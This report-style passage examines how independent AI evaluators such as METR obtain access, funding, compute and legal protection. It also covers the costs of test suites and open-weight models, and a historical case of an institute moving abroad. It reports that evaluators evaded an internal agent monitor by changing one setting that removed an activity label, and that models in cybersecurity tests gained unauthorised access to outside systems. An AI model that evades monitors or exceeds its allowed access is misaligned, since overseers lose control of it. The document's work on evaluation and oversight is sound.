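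Company records help an evaluator judge whether its results are meaningful. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. But METR had to trust that OpenAI's answers were accurate.

In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the live systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. One monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing one setting removed the label, so the monitor missed the agent's activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

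An outside request for records can be enough to expose a problem that a developer missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes one such case. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident.

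Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to run an audit at either of the top two levels. Cotra's objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is more basic. She worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, an evaluator with complete access could still be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

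### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

Adan and colleagues have studied who holds control in AI evaluation, using four dimensions:

- Power: who decides what to test, and who controls the resources the test needs?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the system?
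- Independence: can the evaluator choose, run, publish and continue its tests without anyone's approval?

Power over AI safety evaluations can be divided into design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority covers the choice of harms, tasks, measures and scoring. Infrastructure authority covers compute, data, funding and model access. An evaluator can have one without the other. It can also have only part of the design authority, for example if it writes test questions that another organisation scores by its own rules.

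The researchers applied these questions to twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users between November 2022 and December 2025. They looked only at public documents. Three people each coded every project separately, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
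|---|---|---|---|
| Africans | Africans | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti, on the sentiment of tweets | High |
| Africans | Partly Africans | Lelapa AI's language model InkubaLM | Partial |
| Africans | Outsiders | The test sets Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench | Partial |
| Africans | No models run | A Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical test; a Rwandan review of AI in universities | Over their own analysis only |
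| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents | Minimal |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Kenya's part in an international multilingual test | None |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | A Spanish study of fetal ultrasound; an American study of medical chatbots | Not assessed |

Teams that controlled a study's design but not its resources were never more than partly independent. For Uhura, the African research community Masakhane translated two English test sets into six African languages and ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. It published the results freely. But OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors, and either company could have ended the work by closing an account.

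Lack of hardware doesn't explain every case. The Spanish team ran its ultrasound study on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries collected scans for it, and ten of their staff became co-authors, but the paper credits none of them with designing the study or analysing the results.

The twelve projects are too few for statistics, and they aren't representative because they are the ones that left good public records. The researchers acknowledge that their main result is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat grants as the evaluator's own resource, and Sunbird AI bought its computing time with a grant. If donors have as much influence as cloud companies, Sunbird AI would rank lower in the table, and SAfriSenti would be the only project with high independence.

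The researchers plan to study evaluators in rich countries next. They would probably find METR similar to Uhura, because METR designs its own tests but needs developers' continued agreement to run them on unreleased models.

### The three joint exercises

Kenya's two entries in the table come from joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. Adan and colleagues coded what all ten members did in the network's three published exercises to test whether poverty alone explained the African pattern.

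The United States, Britain and Singapore ran the first exercise in November 2024, and its report doesn't name the other participants. In February 2025 Singapore led a test of two models in ten languages, using its own platform and scoring tools, while Britain led one on cybersecurity. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Kenya only marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise. In the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models in any exercise either, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to work on translation and analysis. An institute may also have run models without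 it appearing in the report.

This division of work caused a practical problem in the third exercise, where AI models did some of the scoring. They disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test, including its scoring.

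### Pressure without a threat

Developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. An evaluator that wants to test the next model may therefore soften its wording without anyone asking it to.

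Voluntary access can also bias the field even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer works with five lenient evaluators and five strict ones. Each year it invites back 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones, perhaps because the lenient ones are more pleasant to work with. After four years, an average of 3.3 lenient evaluators and 0.6 strict ones would remain. Without any threats or altered reports, the strict share would have fallen from half to about a sixth.

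Credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis shows the danger of letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues recount that banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

### How freely METR disagreed with Anthropic

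METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure. Anthropic regularly reports on the risks from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues among other things that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. METR's reviewers read the internal version.

METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report under a weak contract, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic but didn't change any conclusion.

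METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

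METR published two more documents on November 5, after an assessment with much deeper access and better terms. METR could now disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

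Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR shared its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

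METR thus had stronger rights in November than in October but could show its readers less of its evidence, probably because it had deeper access and an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. The October reviewers published everything they wrote. The November assessment probably rests on better evidence, but its readers have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence they can't see.

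METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In May it published a critical review of an earlier Anthropic report, and by the autumn it had more access than before. Other evaluators may not be as safe. METR is well known, and journalists would notice if Anthropic dropped it. A small organisation that lost its access after a harsh report might struggle to interest anyone in the story.

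### Why developers limit access

Developers have reasons to be careful about access and publication. Anyone who steals an outside evaluator's login might be able to copy a model or remove its safety controls. A published description of a flaw in a monitor could help criminals. Evaluators who work in a company's offices will overhear things that competitors would pay to know.

Most of these dangers justify controlling how evaluators handle information, but not refusing them access. An evaluator who uses a company laptop in the company's office doesn't need a remote login. A report can leave out the details of a flaw until the company has repaired it. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer and take no copies away. A contract can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a year or so. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator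 bound by such a contract might pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to move to a competitor the next day.

Legal risk is harder to deal with. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer that invites evaluators in may create similar evidence against itself, a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing access. This is a good argument for making access compulsory, since every developer would then run the same risk.

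### What an access agreement should contain

The clause on editorial control is the most important. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that a developer may redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The exception for commercially sensitive material is the weak point because it can cover almost any detail of how fast a company's research is moving, which METR was trying to assess in November.

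A clause that lets the evaluator tell readers when redactions affect its conclusions helps, but the evaluator needs to see both the redacted and unredacted versions to judge this well. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator who would make binding decisions when a company refuses a request for information. The arbitrator could also rule on disputed redactions.

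Some developers may want an exit clause that lets them block a report, as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. Charnock and colleagues think this could persuade reluctant companies to take part. But a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were worst, so readers should treat a blocked report as bad news.

Evaluators should also disclose their conflicts of interest. American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule barring people from evaluating a developer if they or their close family own shares in it. Charnock and colleagues would not exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few qualified people would remain. That seems right for former employees, but the shortage is a weaker reason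 to exempt shareholders, because they can sell their shares.

An evaluator's fee should not depend on the result of the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' group, includes this among its minimum conditions for credible assessments inside companies. Because an evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope for another contract, Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory levy on developers. They would keep part of the money in a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

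A safe harbour protects researchers who never signed an access agreement. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI that would shield researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. The idea came from computer security, where the American cybersecurity agency CISA advises organisations to treat good-faith research that follows their published rules as authorised.

The proposal has gained support since then, but much of that support is for narrower versions. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wanted protection only for people who follow established good practice. Charnock and colleagues would write a safe harbour into the contract of an evaluator whom the developer has already invited. A draft federal bill would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. All three are useful, but an unlicensed critic with a paid account needs the original version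 more than these evaluators do. Even that version only stops a developer from punishing people who test its models, and doesn't oblige it to provide any models to test.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on October 15 Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

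Being inside a company doesn't guarantee enough access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every three months, and would require the developer to give a reason whenever it refused the evaluators information. They compare this with American nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident government inspectors, and with slaughterhouses, which can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

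Embedded assessment is currently weaker than nuclear inspection because Anthropic and OpenAI promised access voluntarily and can withdraw it, while a nuclear plant can't make its inspectors leave. Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have made its staff more careful about what they say.

Kalkar and colleagues fear that embedding will make it normal to evaluate AI according to the developers' priorities and view of risk. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also come to like them. An evaluation organisation can ask colleagues who work elsewhere to check the findings, or rotate its embedded staff. Rotation is difficult for a small organisation because each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch.

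### What the law requires

The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The EU's AI Act also makes developers share technical information with companies that build products on their models. The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms. Researchers can request data if they show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and a platform that objects has to offer an alternative. This is a useful template for AI because the company can argue about the form of access but can't ignore the request.

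California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It doesn't require them to give outside evaluators access. Newer American laws and bills deal with evaluators directly. Most use the term independent verification organisation, meaning an expert body that the state licenses or approves to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills.

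| Law or bill | Status | What developers must do | Who approves evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Have an outside audit every year from 2028 | No named authority |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nothing; evaluation is voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nothing; pilot with up to five evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection |
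| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nothing; voluntary licence for evaluators | Attorney General |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft, June 2026 | Have an audit every six months | The government's AI testing centre |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Have an assessment every six months | Commerce Department |

Of the enacted laws in the table, only the one in Illinois requires developers to give an auditor access. It covers catastrophic risks and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the companies, but no authority assigns them to companies. One California law creates a system for approving evaluators but doesn't require any company to hire one. A second, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, who must join by 2029. Connecticut encourages voluntary verification by letting companies that pass use the result as supporting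 evidence in civil lawsuits.

### Whether licensing moves the power to the state

A sceptic could object that these laws would only shift control over evaluators from developers to officials. An official who can withdraw licences has the same quiet influence as a developer who can end access, but over every evaluator. If all evaluators needed one federal licence, losing favour with one department could hurt the whole field at once.

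Recent events make the objection stronger. The FRONTIER AI Act would have the Commerce Department license evaluators, but the department's testing centre lost two directors this year and was reportedly ordered to pause its public reports. The Great American AI Act would give licensing to the testing centre. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that approves evaluators should not also carry out evaluations, because of the conflict of interest. The centre carries out evaluations. The draft would also override some state laws, so an evaluator that lost its federal licence might have fewer other places to work.

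But a legal duty also protects the evaluator, as well as moving the power. A developer can end voluntary access without giving a reason, and the evaluator can do little about it, whereas a licensing agency normally has to follow published rules, and an evaluator can challenge its decision in court. That protection is slow. If getting a licence back took as long as the injunction against the visa policy, the evaluator would miss most of the 26 weeks between federal assessments.

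The best protection is to divide the powers. Legislators could require the audits, a body outside government could approve the evaluators, and a separate fund could assign and pay them. Kalkar and colleagues cite ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees, to show that approval doesn't have to come from a government agency. A politician who wanted to remove an evaluator would then have to persuade more than one organisation. The drawback is more bureaucracy in a field with few qualified people, some of whom would have to leave testing to run it.

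Compulsory audits could also leave the public knowing less if developers took them as a reason to stop inviting other reviewers. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the full report would go to the company and the approving body, and to a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get only a short statement of the audit's scope, result and limits. METR's October review gave readers much more information than that.

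Legislators could prevent this by requiring a detailed public report with narrow grounds for redaction. They could also extend a safe harbour to unlicensed researchers. An evaluator that lost its licence for political reasons would then lose access to unreleased models, but could still test released ones and publish its findings.

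## Compute and what can be tested without a developer's permission

An evaluator without an access agreement can still query a closed model through its paid interface, run an open-weight model on rented processors, or train or alter a model. The costs of these options differ widely, and training or altering a model needs much more memory than running it.

### The price of a test suite

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and runs each one 10 times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If each run uses 2 million tokens, the full evaluation uses 4 billion, which costs $20,000 at $5 per million.

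Real bills are more complicated because developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much.

AI agents read far more tokens than they write because the model receives the whole history of the task again at each step. In a run of 40 steps, a model that writes 2,500 tokens per step produces 100,000 tokens but reads 1.95 million. If 5% of the suite's tokens are written, the suite costs $19,200 on Opus 5.5 and $9,600 on Kimi.

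Most of that reading is repetition, so providers store the processed history in a cache and charge less to reuse it. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents reuse more than 95% of their input this way. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists a 90% discount on cached input, which would cut the Kimi bill to about $3,100, or $1.55 a run. This estimate is plausible, since Artificial Analysis reports an average cost of $2.11 a task for running Kimi through its own tests.

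The fictional evaluator's $400,000 in yearly credits would therefore pay for 20 suites at the simple price of $5 per million tokens, or about 129 at the cached Kimi price. An evaluator worried about losing its credits should first check how much of its bill comes from resending the same text.

### The same suite on rented processors

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that they take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. Nvidia's B300 processor has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them can hold the model and the histories of many runs. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, or $86.80 an hour for eight.

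The cost then depends on the server's speed. If it generates 1,000 tokens a second in total across many simultaneous runs, while also processing their input, the suite's 200 million output tokens would take about 56 hours and cost $4,800.

| How the evaluator runs the suite | Cost |
|---|---|
| Paid interface at a flat $5 per million tokens | $20,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $19,200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, no caching | $9,600 |
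| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, 95% of input cached | $3,100 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on a rented server, well tuned and always busy | $4,800 |
| The same server, badly tuned | $27,000 |
| The same server, rented for 30 days to run the suite once | $62,500 |

Idle time and poor tuning change the answer most. The figure for the badly tuned server comes from *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (2026), in which Cai, Frye and colleagues made an older Kimi model 5.6 times more productive by tuning the software. They work for Modal, which sells this service, so they have a reason to stress how hard tuning is. But if they are right that tuning pays only at trillions of tokens, it would not pay for an evaluator with 4 billion.

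Cost also depends on how much the model writes. If it wrote 20% of the tokens instead of 5%, the cached bill would rise from $3,100 to $8,900, and the rented server would cost four times as much. The type of chip can also change the cost substantially. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) found that, for Kimi K3, the previous version, Google's chips delivered between 1.15 and 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as four rivals, including the B300.

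Small changes in rental prices hardly matter by comparison. The B300's price fell by 5.7% in one week in November, which would save less than $300 on the suite. The longer trend is unclear. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, while *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A small evaluator should probably avoid signing a long rental contract while the evidence conflicts.

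For ordinary tests, buying tokens from a company that already runs the model is usually cheaper than renting a private server. The server is worth the extra money when the evaluator wants to study the model's internal activity, keep the test questions secret, or be certain that nobody has changed the model between two tests.

### The price of altering a model

Small research projects can be cheap. Adan and colleagues report that Sunbird AI's speech recognition study took about 20 hours of processor time on chips such as Nvidia's H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave two October prices for renting an H100, $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertisements. At those prices, repeating the study's computing would cost between $55 and $71.

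Altering a leading model through ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer has to store the planned changes to each parameter as well as the parameter itself. For Kimi K3.1 Pro that comes to 45 terabytes, which requires at least 156 B300s and would cost about $1,700 an hour to rent. Researchers can avoid much of this cost by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small add-on. They can also study a smaller model, but then they need some reason to think the larger one works the same way.

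### Cheaper tokens and longer tests

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. When a level of performance is new, its cost falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

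Evaluators get only part of this benefit. The 13-fold figure applies to a customer who switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. An evaluator who wants to know whether Claude Opus 5.5 is dangerous has to test Opus 5.5, whatever it costs. Cheaper models can still do supporting work, such as marking answers. Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) puts the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 times that of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, for equal amounts of input and output.

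Tests also get longer as models improve, because evaluators need longer tasks to find the limits of models that can work for longer. If the 40-step run becomes an 80-step run, the model writes twice as much but reads four times as much, because it rereads a growing history at each step. With caching, the bill for one Kimi run rises from about $1.60 to $4.30. Some new models also write more. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

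If next year's suite had twice as many tasks and each run used four times as many tokens, it would use 32 billion tokens and cost $160,000 at $5 per million. If the price fell 13-fold, it would cost about $12,300. An evaluator of the newest models should budget closer to the higher figure, unless developers cut the price of their best models as fast as competition lowers the price of abilities that older models already have.

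More precise results also cost more. If a model completes a task half the time, the success rate measured over ten attempts has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Halving that error takes 40 attempts and four times the money. Evaluators can save money by repeating only the tasks that affect their conclusion.

### Who can cut off the compute

An evaluator under pressure needs to know who could take its compute away, as well as what it costs.

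| Source | Who can cut it off | Who can use it | Main weakness under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer credits | The developer | Evaluators whom the developer chooses | The supplier is also the subject of the test |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company | Anyone who can pay | Some cloud companies build AI models or own shares in developers |
| US National AI Research Resource | The US government and the companies that contribute | US-based researchers | The same government may have cancelled the evaluator's grant |
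| UK AI Research Resource | The British government | Mainly researchers based in Britain | A foreign evaluator would need a British partner |
| EuroHPC's AI Factories | The EU and the countries that host the machines | European researchers and companies, especially small ones | Priorities favour industry |
| University cluster | The university | Its staff and their partners | The compute goes if the host does |
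| Owned hardware | Nobody at a distance, though a landlord or court could intervene | Anyone who can afford it | It ages, and sits idle between tests |

Many evaluators combine several of these sources. Adan and colleagues found that AfroBench, a test set for African languages, ran on credits from two providers, and IrokoBench on five short-term sources that each needed a separate application. The South African SAfriSenti team used its institution's hardware, supplemented with paid cloud services. It had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label its data. None of the five benchmarking projects in the study documented any compute beyond the current project, so each might have to look for more when the next model came out.

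Public supercomputers are easily big enough for evaluation. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the British programme when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The suite takes about 444 chip-hours on rented B300s, which is equivalent to about five minutes on that many chips. Isambard's chips are older and have less memory, but even if the suite needed four times as many chip-hours, it would occupy the whole machine for only about 20 minutes.

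All three public programmes allocate computing through applications, so to get it in time, an evaluator has to apply before it knows which model it will want to test. An official who disliked the evaluator's work could also reject the application, which would attract less attention than ending a grant. The American programme began as a pilot in 2024 with contributions from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, so public compute isn't always independent of developers.

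Buying a server protects an evaluator from most of these decisions, but it suits a group better than a single organisation. If the fictional evaluator ran its suite ten times a year, at 56 hours a run, the server would be busy for only 6% of the year. Several evaluators could share one, although they would then depend on whoever looked after it.

Most small evaluators would do better with paid accounts at two cloud companies that are in different countries and have no stake in the developer being tested. They should run part of their test suite on both every few months, because software that works on one company's machines often fails on another's.

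### What open-weight models allow

An open-weight model is a useful fallback when a developer refuses access. A saved copy doesn't change, so another team can repeat a test years later and get comparable results. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity or train it further, which a closed model's paid interface rarely allows.

Moonshot AI deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software before it released the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). An outside researcher can now retrain the model and see how easily that ability returns. In October, when the model was available only through Moonshot's own services, nobody outside the company could check its figures. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, less than two weeks after launch.

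Copies of open-weight models are also hard to take away. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro fits on an ordinary external drive, so an evaluator could keep a copy in each of three countries for a few hundred dollars. Many companies will run an open-weight model for customers who can't afford a server. ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers for Kimi K3 in October, so no single provider could stop the work.

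One provider on the list ran at 150 tokens a second and another at 7. Some providers also compress a model more than others, which can change its answers. An evaluator that switched providers halfway through a study might mistake the effect of compression for a difference between models, so it should repeat some tasks on both services before combining the results.

### How far behind they are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days the leading open-weight models lagged behind closed models. For each open-weight model's score on an index of AI ability, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

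The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights. It has since grown to 93 days because it increases by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

Both figures may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compared 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. One explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best unreleased ones is probably wider.

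A gap of a few months between open-weight and closed models is small enough for much safety research. A team that wants to study how models recognise tests, or whether a monitor can catch a misbehaving agent, can learn a lot from a model as good as last summer's best. The gap matters more for research on whether the newest models have gained a dangerous ability. By the time an open-weight model has that ability, companies may have been using closed models with it for months.

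Testing an open-weight model, even one as capable as Claude, wouldn't show how Claude behaves. Equally capable models can differ in how often they deceive users because their developers trained them differently. If an open-weight model such as Kimi schemes in a test, evaluators have a good reason to run the same test on Claude, but until they do, they don't know whether Claude would scheme in it too.

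Outside researchers have even less access to the safeguards around a closed model. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking the company's live systems, and could not have found it by studying Kimi. Researchers also can't learn from an open-weight model what a developer's staff let its agents do inside the company. Developers usually publish weights without full training records, so researchers may not even be able to tell how the open-weight model itself came to behave as it does.

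### Dependence on Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which creates a political risk for evaluators elsewhere. American politicians who support testing Chinese models may not support an American non-profit that uses one as its main research tool, and the groups that already attack evaluators would find this easy to criticize publicly.

A legal ban on Chinese models would do more damage than bad press. If the United States forbade companies to run them, American providers would all drop them at once, leaving evaluators with far fewer suppliers. An evaluator could prepare by finding a provider in another country, though a ban might also cover American customers of foreign services.

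An evaluator that had to give up Chinese models could switch to Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, so switching would put the evaluator another 84 days behind. That would be inconvenient but would not stop most research. Keeping a test suite working on both Kimi and Ergo takes little work and would make the switch much quicker.

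Moonshot could also stop publishing weights for its own reasons. According to Huxiu, citing Bloomberg, the company told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion by August, and it is preparing to go public. Shareholders may ask why it gives away a model that 26 other companies can sell. Evaluators would keep the copies they had downloaded, but those would fall further behind the newest models each month.

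## Moving an evaluator or its work to another country

An evaluator can copy an open-weight model to a server abroad in an afternoon, but moving the evaluator itself takes months because its staff need visas and its contracts, money and legal status are tied to a particular country. There is no well-documented case of an AI evaluator moving abroad under pressure, so the closest evidence comes from research institutions that left Germany in 1933 and Hungary in 2019.

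### The Frankfurt institute's early preparations

The Institute for Social Research opened in Frankfurt in the 1920s as a centre for Marxist scholarship. Felix Weil, a rich young Marxist, paid for its building and library, and his father Hermann, who had made a fortune in Argentine grain, covered the running costs. The family promised the institute a fixed sum each year instead of an endowment (Fleck 2022, *The Political Economy of the Frankfurt School*). The institute therefore depended on one family, much as Epoch AI depends on one foundation.

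Max Horkheimer became director in July 1930. The following January he announced that the institute would open a branch in Geneva, at the invitation of the head of the International Labour Organization. Horkheimer's friend Friedrich Pollock set up the office. The branch was supposed to collect data for a study of workers' attitudes, but Jay (1973) writes in *The Dialectical Imagination* that the institute's leaders also thought they might have to go into exile.

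In July 1932, six months before Hitler became chancellor, the people who managed the Weils' fortune created a holding company in Rotterdam. Its books listed the money behind the institute only as accounts XI and XII, and only the company's administrators knew who the owners were. Fleck's date of 1932 for the transfer to Holland is probably better than Jay's date of 1931, because Fleck draws on recent research into the company itself.

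When the Nazis came to power, they took the institute's building, which they gave to their student organisation, and most of its library of more than 60,000 volumes, but they didn't get its money. Jay dates the closure to March 1933, while *The History of the IfS*, the institute's own account, says the Gestapo shut it down in July. Nearly all the staff had left Frankfurt by mid-April. One of them, Karl August Wittfogel, went back to Germany from Switzerland and spent months in a concentration camp.

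The staff could work in Geneva but did not see it as a permanent home, because they feared fascism would spread to Switzerland. Pollock went to London in February 1934 to negotiate with William Beveridge, whose rescue council was running out of money, and concluded that a move there was unlikely. Paris was no more promising. That May, Horkheimer visited New York, where several Columbia University professors already knew the institute, and Columbia's president offered him a building. Horkheimer was so surprised that he wrote a four-page letter to check he had understood.

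Even with an office and money abroad, the institute took more than 15 months after Hitler's appointment to find a lasting host. It could afford to search that long because its endowment still earned about $30,000 a year, eight times the Rockefeller Foundation's average grant to a displaced scholar.

### How the founder lost control

Once the money was abroad, other people managed it. Felix Weil spent part of the 1930s in Argentina, where his sister's new husband was trying to get hold of the family fortune. In an interview by Blumenfeld and Roggerone (2026), Weil's biographer Hans-Peter Gruber describes many lawsuits, meant partly to break the contract that funded the institute. In 1935 the sister paid 2.5 million Swiss francs to be released from the contract, roughly what she would have owed over 20 years.

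Around the same time, Weil gave his share of the family foundation to the institute's new legal body in Geneva, and Pollock replaced him as its director. Pollock later moved the institute's American money into foundations and companies that he ran. In 1937 he lost about $1 million on investments, which Fleck notes would have paid for 250 of the Emergency Committee's one-year grants. Weil gave another $100,000. In Frankfurt, Weil had an office next to the director's, but the institute reserved no room for him in New York.

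Fleck suspects that Horkheimer and Pollock exploited Weil like con men, though he isn't sure. Gruber's evidence suggests otherwise, since Weil kept working for the institute in exile and attacked the two men only near the end of his life, after both had died. Either way, Weil had given up any means of stopping Pollock's investments. An evaluator that sets up a body abroad should write down who can remove that body's directors, and have an outside accountant check its books every year.

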